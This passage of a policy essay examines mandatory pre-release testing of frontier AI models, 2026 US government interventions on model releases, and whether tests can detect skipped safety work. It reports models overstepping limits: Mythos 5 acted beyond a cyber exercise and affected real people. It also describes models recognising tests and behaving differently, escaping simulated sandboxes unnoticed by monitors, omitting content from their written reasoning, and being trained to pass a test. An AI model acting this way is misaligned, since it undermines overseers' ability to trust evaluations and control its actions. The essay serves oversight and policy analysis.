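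The leader's lead shrinks if its model takes longer to test than the rival's. The first model with a new ability is likely to be the slowest to test, because the evaluator has to design new tests for it and agree on what counts as safe. The evaluator can then test a rival's similar model faster, because that work is already done. If the leader's model takes 60 days to test and the rival's takes only 30, a lead of about 30 days shrinks to a day or less.

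A capability threshold can have the same effect. If the leader's model is just above the threshold and the rival's is just below it, the rival can release on 1 April without waiting, even though customers may not notice much difference between the two models. A developer close to the threshold might then hold back some of its model's abilities to avoid the test, which would be good if those abilities were the dangerous ones.

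A rule that narrows the gap between developers could make the leader less careful. A developer with a large lead can take precautions without falling behind, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, but one whose lead has just disappeared has more reason to cut its safety work. Some people would still welcome such a rule because it spreads power among more companies.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

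Private evaluators could end the queue, but if each developer chooses and pays its own, evaluators that often find fault lose clients to those that rarely do.

In the earlier example of two developers, a test that catches three quarters of omissions deters developers from skipping safety work if the penalty is above 2, while a test that catches a quarter needs a penalty above 18. If the law sets the penalty at 10 for every developer, one whose evaluator uses the stricter test will do the work, and one whose evaluator uses the more lenient test will skip it. A developer that wants to skip the work will look for the lenient evaluator, so the strict one will mainly examine developers that would have been careful anyway.

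The government can license evaluators and withdraw the licences of careless ones, but it may not learn who was careless until after an accident. It can also take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. There is good evidence for this approach from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on some of the factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

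Frontier AI has far fewer companies and qualified evaluators than the industries where inspectors measure chimney smoke. If a country had only three evaluators, random assignment might give a developer one that has worked for its main competitor, or one that knows little about biological weapons. A regulator would probably have to draw from a separate list of evaluators for each kind of test. A month of trying to break a model's safeguards is also much harder to repeat than a smoke measurement.

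### Whether testing rules protect the largest companies

Critics often suspect that large developers want testing rules because the rules keep out smaller rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed mandatory evaluations of some kind, and both could easily pay for them. A company can also gain from a rule by helping to write it. If officials base a standard on one developer's existing methods, that developer already complies, while a newcomer with a different but equally good method has to change its method.

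Supporters can reply that most proposals exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposal sets a spending threshold of $1 billion a year on AI research. For a company at that threshold, $1 million of computing for safety tests is a tenth of a percent of its research spending. The chips needed to train a frontier model keep out far more competitors than the test would.

This reply is strong for start-ups that build small models or adapt other companies' models. It is weaker for a company growing towards the threshold, which may face a large new cost just as it becomes a serious competitor. Duties that increase gradually would help, as would pooled funding, in which every covered developer pays a share of its revenue into a common fund that pays for all the tests. If the fund needed $100 million a year, a company with 40 percent of the industry's revenue would pay $40 million and one with 1 percent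 would pay $1 million. Pooled funding also makes random assignment practical, because no evaluator's fee depends on the developer it examines.

A high threshold can miss capable models. Tech Policy Press warns that developers can arrange their training to stay below a limit on computing power, and can later make a model more capable with cheap further training. It recommends using any threshold only as a first screen, along with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for later changes.

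None of these measures stops large developers from shaping the standard. The best protection is probably to publish the draft so that smaller companies and outside experts can object to it. Large developers may sincerely believe in a rule that also suits them, but their motives matter less than the rule's effect on their competitors.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, sees the danger as coming from officials rather than from large companies. It argues that a regulatory choke point becomes "a tool of political power", however good the intentions behind it, and prefers the voluntary testing period that Ball and Frazier proposed. The United States tried a largely voluntary system in 2026, and officials still ended up with considerable power over releases.

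### Executive Order 14409

The White House first planned for President Trump to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. Under a leaked draft, the government would ask developers for access to powerful models up to 90 days before release. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning and reportedly told him that some in the industry worried a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies down.

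Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, notes that the revision cut the 90 days to 30 and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would use the process to decide which models were covered. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners would get the model before the public, so the public might have to wait longer than 30 days.

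The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security explains that Trump could not lawfully have used the order to create one anyway, because it cites no statute that would allow it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the framework might miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. A voluntary rule also doesn't help a careful developer in a race, because that developer could lose 30 days to a rival that declined.

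### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar every foreign national from using two models that Anthropic had launched three days earlier. These were Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model for approved users. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

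The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had told the company about a possible jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said that the flaws found this way were minor and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could find them too.

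Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total testing its safeguards by attacking them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely to exist, as they do for every model. It argued that if the government withdrew models across the industry because of narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially stop.

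Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak trivial, and officials may have known more than they told the company. A small demonstration might also have pointed to a larger weakness in a model that was far better at hacking than GPT-5.5. But the government published no evidence that would let anyone check these possibilities.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls these rules a strained fit for an AI model. A model's answers do not exist until it generates them, and the bureau that administers the rules has said that potential access alone is not a release of technology. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era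 rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

Anthropic spent much of June negotiating in Washington. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the company to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Lutnick's conditions included a promise to look for security risks and deal with them. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), but other developers could not tell from that word what their own models would have to do.

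### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 and had been showing officials what the model could do. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

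OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had planned to open the model to everyone that day. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI met officials, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But refusing would have been risky, because OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor.

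### A framework that few have read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The test and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, which would leave out biological weapons and most of the other dangers that concern supporters of mandatory testing.

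In August the White House showed the finished framework to a selected group of companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked it to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays the coalition's argument that this selective access favours the biggest developers. A company that has read the rules can prepare its safeguards and plan a release date without guessing. Under the executive order, a company that has not read them can at least ask the government whether its model is covered.

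A government has good reasons to keep some details of its testing secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to do well on them, and a published list of the attacks that worry the NSA might help an attacker. But a government can hide the questions and still publish the length of the review, the kinds of model it covers and a developer's right to challenge a decision.

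### Washington before London

The administration's influence also reached testing abroad. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. According to the Financial Times, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations had received the model. Anthropic did not explain why.

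Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the United States had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies". After the White House reportedly dropped the request in October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the UK AI Security Institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

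Losing one evaluator may let a developer release sooner, but it also removes a second opinion for everyone else from testers who do not answer to the American government. That opinion matters more if the American testers are under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that officials at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

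The administration's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must also report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic itself decided on the next long delay. On 30 November it postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials have asked for other delays since GPT-5.6, because neither officials nor developers have to disclose a voluntary request.

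The following table covers the main requests and orders of 2026.

| Developer and model | What the government wanted | Legal basis | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | No access for foreign nationals | Export control directive | Off the market for 19 days, three days after launch |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No access for foreign nationals | Export control directive | Trusted partners regained access after 14 days; controls ended after 18 |
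| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Release to approved partners first | None; a request | Public release 13 days late |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, new models in September | No British testing before an American review | None; a reported request | Not known |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, new models | Access for CAISI before release | Voluntary agreements | Not known |

### Critics and defenders

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest case against the system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. A developer that has seen the government withdraw a rival's model will treat the next request as an order.

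Conner's main concern is favouritism. Officials could block one company's model and let through a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. They could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. When the June directive arrived, the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He presents the worst cases as possibilities and gives no evidence that they have happened.

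Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, that the public does not know which models the framework covers, who has a copy, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

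The White House denies that it approves model releases. Shortly before the public release of GPT-5.6, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. This accurately describes OpenAI's legal position, but a week earlier Anthropic had needed the Commerce Department's consent to bring its models back.

A source familiar with the OpenAI request gave Axios a better defence, saying that GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos and that the administration wanted adequate safeguards for every model of that calibre. On this account, the government treated the two companies alike because their models posed similar dangers. The threat was serious enough to justify some action before Congress could pass a law.

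OpenAI called the limited preview the best route to a wide release, but said this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default" because it kept useful tools from customers and network defenders. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent and fair statutory process, but that the June directive did not meet that standard.

Before Trump signed the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the voluntary framework. They accepted that choosing trusted partners would let officials pick winners and losers, but thought the cyber threat justified it. They argued that without a settled process, the government would still get access to models, but through private contacts and on terms that varied by case. The export directive, two weeks later, was a much harsher version of what they feared.

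### Discretion and the race

Whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI equally depends on whether one compares the time they lost or the procedures they faced. They lost similar amounts of time, 19 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6. The procedures were quite different, because OpenAI received a request before launch and kept its first customers, while Anthropic received an order on a Friday evening and had to cut off people who were already using its model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* points out that a frozen model sends paying customers elsewhere. A recall can therefore cost more than a delay of the same length, because businesses have to replace a tool they had built into their work.

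The public record doesn't show whether the government tolerated the same risk from both developers. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, officials removed one model and left another on sale with the same weakness. If the jailbreak gave access to more of Fable 5's abilities than the demonstration showed, the difference in treatment was justified.

The larger problem for the race is that the delays did not clearly depend on safety work. A penalty discourages developers from skipping safety work only if careless developers are more likely to suffer it than careful ones. In the earlier example, a test that catches half of omissions needs a penalty of more than 6 if careful developers are never penalised. If officials also penalise careful developers 40 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 30, about two thirds of what a careful developer earns. The real chances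 are unknown, but Anthropic's thousands of hours of testing did not protect it, and the government did not say what would have. A developer might reasonably conclude that good relations with officials would help it more than another month of work on safeguards.

This is evidence against relying on unpublished rules and case-by-case requests to put competing developers on an equal footing, but it is much weaker evidence against a statute. Both interventions happened within one month, while agencies were still writing the framework and dealing with their first models of a new class. Secrecy, haste, the quarrel between Anthropic and the Defense Department, and the use of export rules never meant for this purpose may all have affected the outcome, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

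Under a law with published criteria, a developer would know in advance what to do and would have grounds to object if a rival got easier terms. Much would still depend on the officials who applied the law, because most bills that let the government suspend a dangerous model leave someone to judge how much danger justifies suspension. Anthropic might still have lost Fable 5 on 12 June under such a law, but it would have had a stated reason to respond to and, under some of the bills, a hearing before a judge or hearing officer.

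## Whether a test can detect skipped safety work

A penalty deters developers from skipping safety work only if it falls more often on careless developers than on careful ones, so a test has to distinguish between them.

### False passes and false failures

A test gives a false pass when it clears a model whose developer skipped safety work, and a false failure when it rejects a model whose developer did that work. A false pass lets the careless developer keep its lead, while a false failure makes safety work less worthwhile because the developer is penalized despite doing it.

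In the earlier example of two developers, if a test fails three quarters of the models whose developers skipped the safety work and never fails a careful developer's model, the penalty has to exceed 2. If the test also fails 60 percent of careful developers' models, the penalty has to exceed 10, and if it fails 75 percent of them, no penalty works. A stricter pass mark reduces false passes but increases false failures, so the tester needs better evidence to reduce both.

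Errors also make officials less willing to act. Suppose developers submit 20 models in a year and have skipped safety work on four of them. If a test catches three of those four and wrongly fails two of the other 16, two of the five failures are undeserved. Any developer whose model fails can then plausibly argue that it is one of those two.

A test of the finished model doesn't have to measure how much safety work the developer did. If a developer makes a safe model with half the usual work, the public loses nothing when it passes. Skipped work is a problem when it leaves flaws in the model that the test is too short or too predictable to find.

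### Capability tests

Most capability tests would give the same result whether or not the developer had built any safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. A tester who switches off the safeguards to measure the model's full abilities gets the same result for both.

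A test result can also be hard to turn into a pass or a fail. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of scientists use it on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, but no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the company's safety documents, agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. If nobody sets the number in advance, a developer can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the result.

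A capability test reflects safety work when the developer has tried to remove the capability itself, as Moonshot did by taking material about cyberattacks out of its training data. For other models, the test mainly shows how much protection they need.

### Safeguard tests

Safeguard tests come closer to measuring safety work, because a developer that builds no protection against requests for weapons will usually fail one within minutes. They can also distinguish between developers that have all built some protection. The British government's late-2025 announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that protection varied across companies. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Some of the variation across companies probably reflects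 how much work each one did, although they also differ in skill.

The institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. If passing required that no jailbreak exist, careful and careless developers would both fail, which was Anthropic's complaint when the government withdrew Fable 5. A useful test has to measure how much effort a jailbreak takes.

As safeguards improve, that measurement takes longer. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak took ten minutes for one generation of models and about seven hours for the next. Another 40-fold increase would bring it to about seven weeks of full-time work for one person. A single tester with two weeks would probably find nothing in that model, or in a rival's model that would take only three weeks to jailbreak, so both would pass.

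The number of attempts also limits what a test can show. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. Showing that safeguards stop at least 99 of every 100 attempts therefore takes about 300 attempts without a success, and showing that they stop at least 9,999 of every 10,000 takes about 30,000. Software can make that many attempts, but attempts that resemble each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

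The tester also has to measure the right thing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If Anthropic is right, it improved the safeguards by making them more precise, and a test that counted refusals would have given it a lower score.

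Safeguard tests provide little evidence about protections that customers never encounter. For example, no number of attempts to jailbreak the finished product would have revealed OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face.

### Tests of a model's own tendencies

A large part of safety work is training a model not to do harm unprompted, for instance by sabotaging research. Tests for such tendencies are reliable only to the extent that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes this less certain.

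Models now often recognize that they may be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases in one test. Anthropic's own assessment used tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company looked for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

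Suppose a model recognises 96 of every 100 test situations as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in half of the situations it does not recognise. The test would record misbehaviour in 2 percent of cases, the same score as a model that misbehaves 2 percent of the time everywhere. In real use, though, the first model could misbehave half the time, 25 times as often as the second.

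Real models may be far from this. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would, which is what Anthropic trains Claude to do. Awareness might also affect only harmless choices. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

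In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 went beyond its permitted limits in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic acknowledges that the model voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The drop could come from better safety training or from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI had already disagreed about this question in October, when they compared Mythos 5 with newer models. If two organisations with unusually good access cannot settle whether safety work produced an improvement, a regulator will struggle to reward a developer for that work.

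### The case of Mythos 5

Before releasing Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged its behaviour to be roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of all the company's other earlier models. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. It also reported that the model showed significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always say so.

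In July, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with its cyber safeguards switched off and internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, investigators found no real-world harm, and UK AISI said the setup did not reflect commercial use. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty from this and similar incidents.

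The Mythos 5 case was at most a partial false pass. Anthropic had warned of the tendency, and the incident is not evidence that it skipped any safety work. But even with full access to its own model, Anthropic had been more confident than it later thought justified. The outside tester exposed the problem by accident while measuring something else.

Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. The institute's researchers recreated the incident in simulations, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. A developer whose model fails such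 a test can argue that the failure is false because the model knew nobody was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat the bad behaviour as important evidence anyway.

### Less to read, and more to miss

Testers have usually checked suspiciously good behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's December findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though not over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often this happens in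 ordinary use.

The institute also instructed models to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. These tests used a pre-release version with its protections off, and the figures show what the model can do when instructed, not what it tends to do.

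In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing and monitoring AI systems might become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported, based on tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

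### Training to the test

A developer can also improve its score without improving its model much. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in experiments at Anthropic. The test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 percent of the time.

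The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and showed an AI system declining the unethical option. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI system also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent, so the problem was nearly solved as measured by the test.

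Training a model to behave well in dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce its misbehaviour in separate audits that the training had not imitated. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in this way. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such methods risky because "they reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much safer in general.

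The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which an AI system gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations did not resemble the test, but they produced the same improvement on it with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The model also did better on a broader assessment.

If a law fixed this test as the standard and published it, a developer that trained on imitations of the test and one that trained its model more broadly could both score 1 percent, and the regulator could not tell them apart. Broad training took fewer resources in these experiments, so a developer that knew about it would have no reason to cheat. But somebody had to discover the method and check it against separate audits, and a developer in a hurry could skip both steps and still be rewarded for a lower score on the public test.

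A published test can also leak into training unintentionally, because models learn from internet text that may include the test and discussions of it. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that the models could not have learned about them from it. A regulator could not take this precaution when testing new models with questions published before those models were trained.

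### Time, money and people

Outside testers often get only days or weeks with a model. They reportedly had a few days with o3, and CAISI had 13 days for its additional tests of GPT-5.6. The voluntary federal framework gives testers at most 30 days. Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities reportedly took two months to find.

The number of models adds to the pressure. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, or about one every 24 days. CAISI had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements with developers.

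CAISI does this with very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, less than the figure in Sexton's memo and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the prices assumed earlier, the computing OpenAI used for automated attacks on one model's safeguards would cost a tenth of CAISI's allocation. The story describes the centre as tiny. Its director was out within days of being hired in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. It has also stopped publishing its findings. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials, which would be a serious loss for such a small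 agency.

Even a well-funded tester can become unavailable. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations to tighten internet access controls, add live monitoring and reconsider its test design. It resumed most of its work about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If British law had required those evaluations before release, developers would have had to wait or release their models without them.

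Even with more money and staff, testers would have to decide what counts as a pass. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that experts have not agreed on how to measure loss of control, or even a model's capability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Secret and unannounced tests

The obvious way to keep developers from training on the test questions is to hide them, as the federal government does in its classified tests of cyber capability. A regulator could also give each model both a public test and a hidden one. If a model misbehaved in 1 percent of the public cases and 15 percent of similar hidden ones, the gap would suggest that the developer had trained it to pass the public test.

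Hidden questions are hard to keep hidden, because testers usually run them on the developer's computers, where the developer may be able to record them. The questions would have to be replaced after each use or run on government machines. Secrecy also does little to prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a contrived situation it has never seen before. Unannounced tests on the version customers use would look more natural, but they can happen only after release, when a careless developer already has its lead.

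Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the federal process because the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that research centres with security clearances and no funding from AI developers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. An independent expert could then at least notice if a developer had failed by mistake.

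### Safety cases

A regulator can ask the developer to show that its model is safe enough, instead of asking a tester to find a danger. The developer can show this with a safety case, a structured argument in which each claim rests on evidence or on narrower claims. The nuclear and rail industries use the same approach.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. Its argument about misaligned models has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The claim that such misalignment is very unlikely rests on four further arguments, which cover experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the company trained these models, and its alignment assessment.

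This makes some omissions visible. A developer that never studied covert abilities would have nothing to write under that claim, and a reviewer would notice the gap without testing anything. But the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence, and a skilled writer can make thin evidence look adequate. Some of the evidence also comes from the same tests that evaluation awareness undermines. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its own report that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

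### Audits of the developer's process

An auditor can check directly whether a developer did the safety work by examining computing logs, test results, staff schedules and records of what the company fixed. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have settled the dispute over which model versions the company tested before releasing o3, while someone testing the released model might never learn the answer.

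The case for looking at the process is growing stronger because risks now emerge earlier, during development, as UK AISI observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute wants to help write technical standards for this work but does not seek to impose them.

Unlike tests, audits show effort better than results, so a developer can satisfy an auditor with thorough records of shallow work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the audits in OpenAI's blueprint would check whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions reasonable. A developer with an undemanding framework would pass, especially if it could choose a lenient auditor.

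### Evaluators inside the company

Two developers began experimenting with closer access for outside evaluators in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

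OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

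An evaluator inside the company can combine the other methods. It can read the training data to see whether the developer included imitations of a test, check a safety case against the evidence left out of it, and question the engineers. With access to the model's internals, it can also try suppressing the signs of evaluation awareness and rerunning a test, which an outsider with ordinary access to the model cannot do. It can start months before release, so its work need not add to the delay.

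When METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusion but could not check much of the reasoning behind it. A regulator with the right to an unredacted copy could check that reasoning.

These arrangements are voluntary, and the company decides whom to admit. An evaluator that hopes to stay has a reason to soften its criticism, and one that works beside the same engineers for a year may come to share their assumptions. Bank examiners, by contrast, have legal powers and work for an employer the bank cannot dismiss. The draft SAFE AI Act would come closer to that model by placing government evaluators inside companies by law. However, few organisations have the necessary skills, and METR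 is already working inside both companies.

### Which omissions would come to light

How well a regulator could tell careful from careless work depends on what the developer skipped. The last column gives a rough judgement of this, assuming the regulator has competent staff and full access.

| What the developer skipped | What would reveal it | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against requests for weapons | Safeguard test | High |
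| The last months of strengthening those safeguards | Long safeguard test by skilled people | Moderate, and lower as safeguards improve |
| Monitoring of models in internal use | Process audit or embedded evaluator | High |
| Dangerous-capability tests on the final version | Process audit or embedded evaluator | High |
| Broad safety training, replaced by training on test-like cases | Hidden tests and a review of the training data | Moderate |
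| A thorough search for harmful tendencies | Embedded evaluator | High for the missing effort, low for what it would have found |

A short government test of the finished model, which is how most people imagine mandatory testing, would reliably catch only the first of these. Such a test is still worth having, because safeguards against biological weapons are among the protections customers are least likely to pay for. To catch most of the others, an evaluator needs to see the developer's records before release and have the right to report what they contain.

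The search for harmful tendencies is the hardest to judge. An evaluator can establish that one developer spent two days on it while a rival spent two months. If both models behave well in every test, the evaluator can reasonably call the first developer careless but cannot tell whether its model is more dangerous.

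## Developers and models outside the rule

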